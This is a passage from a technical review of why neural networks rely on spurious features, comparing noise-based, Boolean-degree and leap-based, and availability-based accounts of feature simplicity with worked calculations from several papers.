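Subsampling provides more direct support. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded examples until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 per cent of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent and an average error of 11.3 per cent. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group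 error on all three datasets.

According to the memorisation argument, subsampling should work better than reweighting, although both balance the groups. Reweighting leaves the smallest-norm solution unchanged, while subsampling removes most of the majority examples that a classifier using the core feature would have to memorise. A strong penalty on large weights also helped large reweighted models, which then no longer fitted every training example.

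### Less noise also means more correct answers

The noise settings also determine predictivity. In the standard simulation, the best estimate of y from the core coordinates is the average of all 100. Averaging reduces the noise variance from 100 to 1, so the result is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its sign is wrong only if the noise is more than one standard deviation in the direction opposite to y. The accuracy is therefore Φ(1) ≈ 84 per cent, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

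Averaging the spurious coordinates in the same way leaves a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the average gives the value of a almost without error. Since a matches the label on 90 per cent of training examples, the less noisy spurious feature also has the higher predictivity, at 90 per cent against 84 per cent for the core feature.

As with colour in Colored MNIST, a learner with no preference for easy features would also rely on the spurious feature. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that combined the two averages optimally for the training distribution would be wrong on 1.8 per cent of majority examples and 54 per cent of minority examples, or 7 per cent overall. The large reweighted models levelled off at a worst-group error of about 55 per cent. Reweighting should have removed the incentive to use the spurious feature, because the attribute a carries no information about the label y once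 all groups count equally, but it does not change the solution that a large model reaches.

Changing the ratio does not separate noise from predictivity either. With the core variance at 100 and the majority share at 0.9, the spurious feature has a predictivity of 77 per cent at a ratio of 1, and it overtakes the core feature at a ratio of about 2. This is roughly where large models begin to do worse than small ones. The memorisation argument itself suggests why. A feature with predictivity p leaves about (1 − p)n examples to memorise, so the feature with the fewest exceptions is more or less by definition the most predictive one. (The match is not exact, because examples that are correct by too small a margin also cost something.)

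The spurious-core information ratio therefore mixes how informative a feature is with how easy it is to learn. Sagawa and colleagues separate the two. They describe the core and spurious attributes as equally easy to estimate, and attribute the difference between the two solutions mainly to the number of examples each has to memorise. They also warn that in real data the label may be a more complex function of the input than the spurious attribute is, and that training may have a separate bias towards simpler functions. They leave that case to future work.

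The warning matters for Waterbirds because a classifier that recognised every bird would have nothing to memorise, while one that used the background would have to memorise 5 per cent of the images. The memorisation argument can therefore explain reliance on the background only if the model misidentifies more than 5 per cent of the birds. It does not explain why birds would be hard to identify.

### From less noisy to simpler

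Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, state that features with a smaller noise-to-signal ratio are simpler to learn. They write each input as x = v_c + v_s + ξ, the sum of a core feature vector, a spurious feature vector and random noise. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as R = σ/‖v‖, where σ measures the noise along the feature's direction and ‖v‖ is the length of its vector. If the two vectors are equally long, (R_c/R_s)² equals the spurious-core information ratio. Otherwise the two differ, because doubling the length of a feature's vector has the same effect on R as halving its noise.

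Their theory covers a network with one hidden layer, which behaves almost like a linear model early in training. In the first phase, the contribution of each feature to the output grows steadily:

- The core feature of a class contributes in proportion to ‖v_c‖² · n_c, where n_c is the number of examples in the class.
- The spurious feature contributes in proportion to ‖v_s‖² · (n_c,s − n_c′,s), the number of examples in the class that have the spurious feature minus the number in the other class that have it.

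Noise has almost no influence on these rates, because it averages out over many examples. In Waterbirds, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds appear on water, a difference of 873, which is smaller than the total of 1,113 waterbirds. So if bird and background were equally strong, the bird would lead at first. The difference in counts can never exceed the size of the class, so a spurious feature can lead in this phase only if it is stronger.

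Noise matters later, once the approximately linear model has converged. With labels of +1 and −1, the core feature then contributes at most about √2 · R_s/R_c to the output for majority examples. If the core feature's noise-to-signal ratio is ten times the spurious feature's, this limit is about 0.14. In this theory, the "simpler to learn" feature is therefore the one that dominates when the linear phase ends, which need not be the one the network learns first.

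The result also requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. A small regression example illustrates how much depends on this. Let the core input be y plus noise of variance σ²_c, let the spurious input be a plus noise of variance σ²_s, and let ρ be the correlation between a and y. Least squares then weights the core and spurious inputs in the proportion

(1 − ρ² + σ²_s) : ρσ²_c

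If the core noise has a standard deviation of 1/4 and the spurious noise 1/40, the core input alone gives the right sign more than 99.99 per cent of the time. When a always equals y, both features are almost perfect predictors, but the spurious input gets 100 times the weight of the core input. In this case noise measures something that predictivity doesn't. But with a minority of 5 per cent, as in Waterbirds, ρ falls to 0.9 and the core input gets more than three times the weight of the spurious one. So small differences in noise matter only when exceptions to the spurious correlation are very rare.

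Yang and colleagues tested the theory on a five-class Colored MNIST in which colour matched the class on 99.5 per cent of training images. For the first two epochs (passes through the data), a small convolutional network's output on majority examples depended almost entirely on colour, and after full training its worst-group accuracy was 0.0 per cent. They used the early separation between majority and minority examples to build a corrective method called SPARE. The network cannot have favoured colour for being more predictive, since the digit always determines the class in this dataset. But the digit is more predictive by only half a percentage point, and handwritten digits are not a fixed vector plus Gaussian noise. The network may have favoured colour because shapes require a more complex function, the possibility that Sagawa and colleagues had set aside.

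Noise has the same role in newer theory. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) splits a linear classifier's worst-group error into a part that rises as the classifier aligns with the spurious direction and a part that falls as it aligns with the core direction. Plain training weights each direction by the inverse of its noise, so less noisy directions count for more. The analysis assumes an extreme correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, much as Yang and colleagues assume a vanishing minority.

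### Other things called noise

Qiu and colleagues classify four papers as measuring simplicity by the amount or variance of noise. One is by Sagawa and colleagues, and another is by Yang and colleagues. "Noise" has a different meaning in the other two.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, represent the core and spurious features as vectors of the same length. They then flip each feature's sign at random, with probability α for the core feature and β for the spurious one. The Gaussian noise is in a separate part of the input and at right angles to both features, so it cannot obscure them. The features differ only in how often each points to the wrong label, which is one minus its predictivity.

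Their main example uses the same rates as the original Colored MNIST, with α at 0.25 and β at 0.1 in one training set and 0.2 in the other. On average, the spurious feature matches the label 85 per cent of the time and the core feature 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that a two-layer convolutional network learns both features, and that the spurious one grows faster at every step. With the linear units in their theorem, each feature's growth at the start of training is proportional to its average agreement with the label, which is 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.7 for the spurious feature and 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the core one. If the rates were swapped, the core feature would grow faster at first. The theorem concerns how fast a network learns features that differ in how well they predict the label, not in how simple they are.

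The fourth paper, which Qiu and colleagues cite as WL21, fits the family even less well. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, study training without labels, in which a network learns to give similar outputs to two versions of the same image. Each input combines a few active signals with dense noise across all coordinates, and this noise is the spurious feature. If the two versions are identical, they share all their noise, and the network learns it. Wen and Li avoid this by giving each version a different random half of the coordinates. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, but each signal is spread widely enough to appear in both, so the network learns the signals.

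The network thus learns noise too readily, which contradicts the idea that less noisy features are easier. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, likewise count dominant noise patterns among the features that are "easy to learn and bad", because a network can use them to memorise examples with rare core features. The extra noise coordinates in Sagawa and colleagues' model also let the network memorise examples.

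Larger variance can also make a feature simpler. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* studies linear regression in which the label depends only on the core feature and no noise obscures that feature. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, the regression learns no spurious correlation on average, because the spurious feature doesn't improve the prediction. With a penalty, it does learn one. The paper ties the simplicity of the spurious feature to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, which is its variance along the direction in which it varies most. A feature with a large spread can change the output through small weights, so the penalty discourages its use less. In the model of Yang and colleagues, larger variance makes a feature harder instead. The two results are compatible because the variance is part of the signal in the first model and obscures the signal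 in the second. To apply either measure to a photograph, a researcher would first have to decide which variation in the grass or the cow is signal and which is noise.

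## Simple as a low-degree Boolean function

Piece count and noise describe a feature, but neither measures how much computation a network needs to learn it. To account for this computation, Qiu and colleagues rank features by how long gradient-based training takes to learn them. If training a network were the only way to find this ranking, the claim that networks learn simpler features sooner would be true by definition. Qiu and colleagues therefore build their features from Boolean functions, because theorists can partly predict from such a function's formula how long it takes to learn.

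### Writing a function as products of bits

The Boolean functions in this work take a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and return +1 or −1. The product x₁x₂ is +1 when the two bits agree and −1 when they differ. Every Boolean function equals exactly one weighted sum of such products, which mathematicians call its Fourier expansion. For example, the function OR returns +1 if at least one of two bits is +1, and its expansion is

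OR(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

If both bits are −1, the sum is ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1. The other three inputs give +1.

The weight on a product is the average of the function times that product over all inputs, so it measures how strongly the two correlate. On the inputs (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1), OR returns 1, 1, 1 and −1, while x₁x₂ is 1, −1, −1 and 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives 1, −1, −1 and −1, which average to −½. The expansion is unique because any two different products are uncorrelated when the bits are uniformly random.

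The Fourier degree of a function is the largest number of bits in any product with a non-zero weight. OR has degree 2, and a function that copies x₁ has degree 1.

Qiu and colleagues use two families of functions. A parity is a single product of k bits, x₁x₂…x_k, and has degree k. It gives no partial credit. If the label is the product of three bits out of twenty, a learner that has found two of them and guesses the third wrongly sees a correlation of zero, just as if all three guesses were wrong. A staircase function adds one bit at a time:

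x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_k

Here x₁ alone correlates with the total, and a learner that has x₁ needs only one more bit to get the next term. Since the total can be larger than 1, Qiu and colleagues use a threshold version that returns +1 if the total is zero or more and −1 otherwise. With three bits, the threshold staircase is ½(x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃), which keeps all the steps and adds a term in x₁x₃.

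### Core bits and spurious bits

Each input in the dataset has n bits. A Boolean function of c core bits determines the label, and another function of s different bits is the spurious feature. The remaining bits are irrelevant. The confounder strength λ is the probability that the two functions agree. To generate an example, one first decides whether they agree, using this probability, and then draws a string at random from all those that fit the decision.

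The core feature therefore predicts every label, and the spurious feature predicts a fraction λ of them. Waterbirds has the same structure, with λ = 0.95. The core bits on their own are still uniformly random, and so are the spurious bits, as long as both functions return +1 and −1 equally often. A product of core bits correlates with the label as strongly as it does with the core function. A product of spurious bits correlates with the label 2λ − 1 times as strongly as it does with the spurious function, or 0.8 times as strongly when λ = 0.9.

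This design separates ease from predictivity, which the noise model of Sagawa and colleagues could not do. A researcher can raise the degree of either function without changing its predictivity, and no noise obscures the bits. Qiu and colleagues used the design mainly to study how a spurious feature delays learning of the core one. The core feature had degree 10 and the spurious feature degree 4 in their main parity experiment, and the degrees were 14 and 7 in the staircase experiment. Both experiments used a λ of 0.9 and a network with 100 hidden units, trained on fresh examples throughout.

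### The Fourier gap

A network can learn a parity only if its gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights, differs between relevant and irrelevant bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, calculated this difference for the first step of training. Their argument is easiest to follow for a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at +1:

1. The unit is active when more than half of the n bits are +1.
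2. The gradient on the weight for bit x_j depends on the average of y·x_j over the inputs that activate the unit, where y is the label.
3. Suppose y is a product of k bits. If x_j is one of them, multiplying by x_j cancels it, because x_j² = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If x_j is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits.
4. The gradient is therefore proportional to the correlation between a product of k − 1 or k + 1 bits and the majority vote of all n bits. Longer products correlate less with the majority, at least up to about half of the bits, so the relevant weights receive the larger gradient.

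Barak and colleagues call the difference in size a Fourier gap. For even k, both the gap and the gradient on the relevant bits shrink in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2). Every two bits added to the parity thus divide the gradient by roughly n. (Qiu and colleagues give the exponent as −(k−2)/2, which is too large by a half, but the error cancels when they compare two parities.)

With both features in the data, the spurious parity's gradient carries the extra factor 2λ − 1. The ratio of the spurious gradient to the core gradient is then, up to constants,

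(2λ − 1) · n^((c−s)/2)

The parity experiment used 20 bits. The formulas require an odd number, so take n = 21. With s = 4, c = 10 and λ = 0.9, the expression is 0.8 × 21³, or about 7,400. But the constants it leaves out are important. The exact correlations with the majority vote, which Barak and colleagues also give, lead to a ratio of

(2λ − 1) · (n − 4)(n − 6)(n − 8) / 105

This is only about 25 at n = 21, although it rises to about 6,500 at n = 101.

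Even a 25-fold lead is large compared with the effect of predictivity. The core parity would have the stronger gradient at the start only if λ were below about 0.52, where the spurious feature is nearly useless. Sampling noise widens the lead further, because a gradient 25 times smaller takes around 600 times as many examples to detect. If the two parities had the same degree, the ratio of the spurious gradient to the core gradient would be 2λ − 1, so the core gradient would be stronger whenever λ was below 1.

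### How hard parities are

A parity is a complex feature for gradient training but not for every learning method. About k log n examples contain enough information to identify the k bits, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, finds them quickly if no labels are wrong. Gradient training instead estimates correlations, and every wrong set of bits has a correlation of zero. Any method that relies on noisy estimates of such averages needs on the order of n^k of them, which is hardly better than trying every possible set.

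Barak and colleagues found that networks come close to this limit. They trained 15 network configurations on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every configuration, problem and batch size from 1 to 1,024, at least one learning rate led to a solution within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Three other configurations, including a Transformer, met this standard only with batches of at least 16. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. In most cases the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly. But the weights on the relevant bits grew steadily while the error barely moved, and no run finished early by luck, so the networks were not searching at random.

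The n^k lower bound is a worst-case result. It guarantees that any given method will struggle with some parity, but not that it will struggle with a particular one. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to prove that gradient descent cannot learn every ReLU network of width proportional to n in a polynomial number of steps, because these networks include all the parities.

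Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that each individual parity is hard to learn for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained from random Gaussian starting weights by gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step. For a k-bit parity, the gradients are nearly always exponentially small in k, and making any real progress takes exponentially many steps. A network with k + 1 hidden units can compute the parity exactly, so the difficulty is not due to a lack of capacity.

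Their result also shows how much the Fourier gap depends on the starting weights. When all weights are +1 or −1, the correlation with the product of all n bits can be as large as about 1/√n, whereas with Gaussian weights it is typically exponentially small. But the theorem covers only very long parities. With starting weights of variance 1, it requires more than 600 relevant bits, so it doesn't apply to the parities of degree 4 and 10 that Qiu and colleagues used. Barak and colleagues found that networks with Gaussian starting weights also succeeded on parities of up to four bits.

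### Long staircases and short parities

Qiu and colleagues use "complexity" to mean training time, which reliably increases with degree only among features from the same family. They note that the time to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, while the time to learn a staircase grows only polynomially. A staircase of degree 14 can therefore be easier to learn than a parity of degree 10.

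The two main experiments show how much the spurious feature's advantage depends on the family of functions. In the parity experiment, the spurious feature starts with a gradient about 25 times stronger than the core feature's. In the staircase experiment, the core feature again has at least twice the degree of the spurious one, but the advantage nearly disappears. The terms of a staircase behave like independent coin flips, and the threshold version takes a vote among them. A single term has a correlation of 0.31 with the outcome when there are seven terms and 0.21 when there are fourteen. Multiplying the first figure by 0.8 for confounder strength gives the first spurious bit a correlation of 0.25 with the label, compared with 0.21 for the first core bit. The network therefore learned the two staircases at about the same time, whereas it learned the spurious parity well before the core one.

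(A threshold staircase is balanced only if its degree is odd. At degree 14, ties push the share of +1 outputs up to about 60 per cent. The calculation still holds, because it needs only one of the two functions to be balanced, and the spurious staircase of degree 7 is.)

Two papers by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz explain why staircases are easier. The first, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), compares x₁x₂x₃ with the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Both have degree 3 and depend on the same three bits. A linear method, which only reweights a fixed set of features, needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either one. A two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the staircase, but not x₁x₂x₃, from a number of examples proportional to n.

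According to the paper, a function can be learned at this rate only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that has not appeared before. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ meets this condition, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because its last term adds two new bits. Some functions meet the condition and still cannot be learned at this rate, typically because of a symmetry, although almost any change to their weights makes them learnable.

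### Counting the largest leap

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) turned this condition into a measure called leap complexity. In any ordering of a function's products with non-zero weight, each product adds some number of bits that did not appear in the earlier ones. The largest of these numbers depends on the order, and the function's leap is the lowest value it can take.

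They conjecture that SGD needs about n^(L−1) steps to learn a function of leap L, or about n steps if L is 1. These estimates omit logarithmic factors and apply when the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows.

| Function | Degree | Leap | Conjectured steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 | n |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 2 | n |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 | n³ |
| Staircase of 14 bits | 14 | 1 | n |
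| Parity of 10 bits | 10 | 10 | n⁹ |

The threshold staircase keeps every term of the ordinary one, so its leap is also 1.

In one simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 units on 100-bit inputs. The target, x₁ plus the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, has degree 14 but leap 5. The error fell in stages with long plateaus between them. The network found x₁ in roughly n steps, the next two products in about n³ steps each, and the last in about n⁴. The leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 predict this order.

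Fourier degree is still the right measure for linear methods, including kernel methods, which need at least on the order of n^D examples or features to learn a function of degree D, whether or not it has a staircase structure. Leap applies to networks that build new features from those they already have. A spurious feature with high degree and low leap would be hard for a linear method but easy for such a network.

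*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) applies the idea to Gaussian inputs instead of random bits, and shows that a target that is the sum of two ReLU units has leap 2. Training first learns the direction halfway between the two units, which has leap 1, and later the direction that distinguishes them, which has leap 2. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) compared two Boolean functions and found that the one with higher leap was also harder for its own training algorithm, an alternative to gradient descent.

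Leap ignores the size of the weights on a function's terms. Adding a staircase with weights of one in a million to a ten-bit parity reduces its leap from 10 to 1, but a network would need an enormous number of examples to detect the added terms. Leap predicts how training time grows with n, but it may be a poor guide to which of two features a network learns first at a particular n. In the staircase experiment, both features have leap 1, so any difference in speed must come from the number and size of the steps.

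### What the proofs assume

The proofs cover less than the experiments. Abbe and colleagues proved their conjecture only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using a two-layer network and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer after the other. The theorem of Qiu and colleagues also concerns layer-by-layer training, in a network whose weights all start at +1 or −1. The procedure takes one large gradient step on the hidden layer, deletes the weights whose gradient is below average, freezes the rest, and then trains the output layer. It learns the spurious parity if the core parity has a much higher degree. The theorem does not show that the network later learns the core parity, and Qiu and colleagues leave analysis of the full course of training to future work.

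In their experiments, they trained both layers together on batches of 64 examples, starting from weights spread over a continuous range. The core parity also falls outside the theory, since Barak and colleagues establish their gap only when n is at least 4k, or 40 bits for a parity of degree 10. With 21 bits, the gradient on an irrelevant bit is still 82 per cent as large as the gradient on a core bit. The network still learned the core parity eventually, so the theory explains the order in which it learned the two features better than how it learned the harder one.

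All these results on parities also depend on uniformly random bits. If each bit is instead +1 three quarters of the time, every relevant bit of a four-bit parity has a correlation of about 0.11 with the label, however many irrelevant bits there are, and the irrelevant bits still have none. A learner can then find the relevant bits one at a time. Barak and colleagues cite earlier work by Daniely and Malach in which networks learned parities because the input distribution revealed which bits mattered. The parity has the same degree under both the uniform and the biased distribution, so degree can measure ease only when the input distribution is also specified.

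How easily a parity is learned also depends on the architecture and the training signal. Paren, who uses the length of a parity to control how available a feature is, cites a 2025 proof about attention heads, the components of a Transformer that select parts of the input. It shows that a single head can efficiently find the relevant bits when a comparable fully connected network cannot. According to *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), Transformers can learn a k-bit parity by breaking it into a chain of two-bit products. The intermediate products help much as the lower steps of a staircase do.

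### Degrees and photographs

Nobody can calculate the Fourier degree of a feature in ordinary photographs. Pixels take many values rather than two, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so products of them are correlated too and the expansion loses the property that made it unique. Converting the images to black and white would solve only the first problem. There would still be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images the size of an MNIST digit, too many to average over, and nobody has a formula for "cow" from which to calculate the degree directly.

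Ranking all Boolean functions by degree becomes impractical even for very short inputs. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) measures complexity by degree together with total influence, the average number of bits whose flipping would change the output. The paper sorts Boolean functions of five bits this way, but sorting those of six bits was infeasible because there are 2⁶⁴ of them.

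For images, Qiu and colleagues therefore rely on an informal ranking. They paired a core task, telling trucks from cars, with three spurious ones, listed in order of increasing difficulty: telling 0 from 1, 7 from 9, and dresses from coats. They followed earlier papers in this and did not calculate any degrees. They argue that the Boolean results apply to images because networks trained on Waterbirds, coloured digits and stacked images show similar learning curves. In the parity experiment, for example, the correlation with the spurious feature rises sharply early on, and the correlation with the core feature rises much later. But any spurious feature that a network learned quickly would show the same early rise, whatever its degree.

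## Easy as strongly present in the input

In the Boolean datasets of Qiu and colleagues, all bits are the same size, so no feature is present more strongly than another. In a photograph, the water behind a duck may cover many more pixels than the duck. Hermann and colleagues propose that such differences help make a feature easy, and that researchers should measure them separately from how well the feature predicts the label. They call this kind of ease "availability", meaning whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict.

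### Amplification and nesting

To vary availability and predictivity independently, Hermann and colleagues generated their own data:

1. Draw a label y, +1 or −1, and two numbers: z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Both have a variance of 1, and their means are yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of either number is the best guess at y from that number alone, so μ fixes the predictivity. A μ of 1.28 gives 90 per cent, and 1.04 gives 85 per cent.
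2. Turn each number into a vector by multiplying it by a random direction in 100-dimensional space and by a factor α, its amplification.
3. In some experiments, pass the vector through a stack of random layers with tanh units, which bend it without destroying the information. The number of layers is the feature's nesting.
4. Add the two vectors to get the input.

Amplification represents larger values or repetition, as when one colour fills many pixels. It scales a feature's noise and signal equally, so it does not change the noise-to-signal ratio that Yang and colleagues use. It also leaves the piece count at 1, because a single cut through zero is still the best rule. Nesting is closer to what the piece count measures, because a network has to undo several non-linear steps to recover the feature. "Availability" thus covers both how strong a feature is and how complicated it is to extract.

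Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut (z_s) in this data, because it is correlated with the core feature (z_c) within each class (0.6 in the main experiments). Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the ideal classifier, which they find by linear discriminant analysis. When the predictivity of z_c is 90 per cent and that of z_s is 85 per cent, this classifier gives z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s. It is right 90.7 per cent of the time, less than one point better than the core feature alone.

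They tested each classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. Its reliance score is 1 if its decisions follow only the sign of z_s, −1 if they follow only the sign of z_c, and 0 if they follow both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the ideal classifier's score. A network can therefore have a positive bias and still rely more on z_c than on the shortcut, z_s. The ideal classifier in this example scores about −0.67, so a network with a bias of 0.53, the value for one they plotted, would score about −0.14.

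### What increased the bias

Hermann and colleagues trained their standard network, which had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, on 3,200 examples to minimise squared error. When both features had a predictivity of 90 per cent, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they also over-relied on a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature.

When the shortcut had a predictivity of 85 per cent and 64 times the core feature's amplification, the bias grew as the network got deeper. Networks with a single hidden layer of linear units were nearly unbiased, but a single layer of non-linear units, either ReLU or tanh, produced a bias. In a separate test with equal amplification, networks favoured a shallow feature over one nested under further random layers.

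Hermann and colleagues then generated images from the two numbers, using z_s to set the colour of a circle and z_c to set the colour of a square. Both shapes appeared at random positions. A ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as its area increased from one to five times that of the square. At four times the area, the bias persisted even when the circle's colour was the less predictive feature.

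For a more natural test, Hermann and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds so that the bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time and the background did so at varying rates. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would. They infer that the background is more available than the bird. A similar test on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature, produced a comparable result.

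They also altered the pictures directly. Networks classified the birds in conflicting images more accurately after training on images with larger birds, grey backgrounds or missing patches of background. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made networks rely more on the bird. The changes affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet as well, although pretraining reduced reliance on the background.

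The Waterbirds results separate availability from predictivity less cleanly than the synthetic ones do. The ideal classifier in the comparison always identifies the bird and background correctly. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 1,200 pictures has to learn to recognise them, and if it often misidentifies the bird, the bird is less than 99 per cent predictive for that network. Blur and noise leave the predictivity of the background's true category unchanged, but they may make land and water harder to tell apart, which would make the background less predictive for the network.

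### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using the neural tangent kernel. This is a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. It stays almost constant during the training of a very wide network, so one can work out from it what the network will learn. The argument goes as follows:

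1. Assume that the examples of each class vary very little. Each class is then almost a single point, at (α_sμ_s, α_cμ_c) for one class and at the mirror image of that point for the other.
2. Find the kernel's eigenfunctions, the basic patterns from which the network builds its output. A linear network has one such pattern, a weighted sum of the two coordinates. A ReLU network has a second pattern, which takes the same value at x and −x. (This step replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.)
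3. Write the trained network as a combination of these patterns.
4. Rescale one feature slightly and calculate how much the shape of the learned function changes. The network is more sensitive to the feature whose rescaling changes the shape more.

In a linear network, the two features always have equal sensitivity. In a ReLU network, their sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, and the difference has the sign of

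α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²

The ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean. If the features are equally predictive, it is more sensitive to the more amplified one. When the shortcut is amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, and their predictivities are 85 and 90 per cent respectively, the shortcut's product is about 52 times the core feature's. The result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, because a difference that first appears in the ninth derivative has very little effect when the rescaling is small.

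The linear half of the theorem does not explain why the linear networks in the experiments were nearly unbiased. Only one pattern is available in the linear case, so rescaling a feature can change the size of the learned function but not its shape. Both sensitivities are therefore zero, whatever the function relies on. But in terms of the original numbers, the function weights z_s and z_c in the ratio α_s²μ_s : α_c²μ_c, which gives the amplified feature much more weight.

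A simpler explanation is that a linear model can cancel the amplification. If the shortcut is 64 times larger, a weight 64 times smaller produces the same output. Squared error depends only on the output, so the best linear fit is the same at every amplification. Its decision boundary is also the same as the ideal classifier's. But gradient descent fits the amplified feature first, so a linear network could still be biased if training stopped early.

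### Linear models that do take shortcuts

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about linear models. Their inputs have a core coordinate that always equals the label, a shortcut coordinate that matches it 90 per cent of the time, and 298 coordinates of pure noise. They multiply the shortcut by 10, which is the same as amplifying it.

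They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss, the usual loss for classification, and reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label in the test data. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40 per cent at test, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was right on only about 30 per cent of the test examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label.

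This happens because the logistic loss keeps falling as a model's outputs grow. As in the model of Sagawa and colleagues, the weights therefore converge to the direction of the smallest-norm solution, here with a margin (the output multiplied by the label) of at least 1 on every example. The shortcut is 10 times larger, so it can produce a given output with one hundredth of the squared weight.

The shortcut fails on about 100 training examples. The model memorises these exceptions by adding their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, to its weights. This raises the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of noise coordinates, d, while the other margins shift at random by an amount that grows only with √d. With few exceptions, many noise coordinates and enough amplification, using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions requires smaller weights than any solution that relies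 mainly on the core feature.

This is close to the memorisation argument of Sagawa and colleagues, but they studied models with more parameters than training examples. This model has 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Sagawa and colleagues also used a noisy core feature, so the shortcut gave extra information about the label. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so an ideal classifier would ignore the shortcut.

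The noise coordinates are essential because, without them, a single exception is enough to make the model ignore the shortcut. Let c and s be the contributions of the core feature and the shortcut to the margin. With no noise coordinates, ordinary examples need c + s to be at least 1, and exceptions need c − s to be at least 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions have c = 1 and s = 0.

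The loss is just as important. Puli and colleagues prove that if a linear model has fewer weights than training examples and gives every example the same margin, it must use only the core feature. Squared error with labels of +1 and −1 reaches zero only when every margin is exactly 1. So a linear model trained to convergence on Puli and colleagues' data with squared error, the loss used in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, would ignore the shortcut.

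| Linear model | Loss | Core feature | Extra noise coordinates | Reliance on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues | Squared error | Right 90% of the time | None | Close to ideal |
| Puli and colleagues | Logistic | Always right | 298 | Greater than on the core feature |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Logistic, groups reweighted | Noisy | More than the number of examples | High |

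The two papers are therefore compatible, but they disagree about how much of the problem is due to the loss. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that discourage margins above a set level, three of their own design and one from earlier work. These raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8 per cent to between 75.9 and 80.5 per cent. But the non-linear networks of Hermann and colleagues were biased even though they were trained with a loss that also penalises margins above 1, so the preference for large margins cannot explain that bias.

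### A hidden penalty on large weights

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* suggests how non-linear units could produce a bias under squared error. In its analysis, linear regression learns a spurious correlation only under a penalty on squared weights, and amplifying a feature matters only under that penalty. Multiplying a feature by 64 lets the model get the same output from a weight 64 times smaller, which reduces the penalty on that weight by a factor of 4,096.

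The paper then considers a network in which the hidden layer has fixed random weights and only the output layer learns. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the trained network gives nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty, even when it is trained without one. The strength of this implicit penalty depends on how nonlinear the hidden units are. In one experiment, a network with tanh units learned a spurious correlation without any explicit penalty, while a network with almost linear units barely learned it.

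This fits the finding that a single non-linear layer is enough to produce a bias. But the theorem requires many more hidden units than training examples, while the networks of Hermann and colleagues had far fewer, and all their layers were trained. The hidden penalty is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the bias in those networks.

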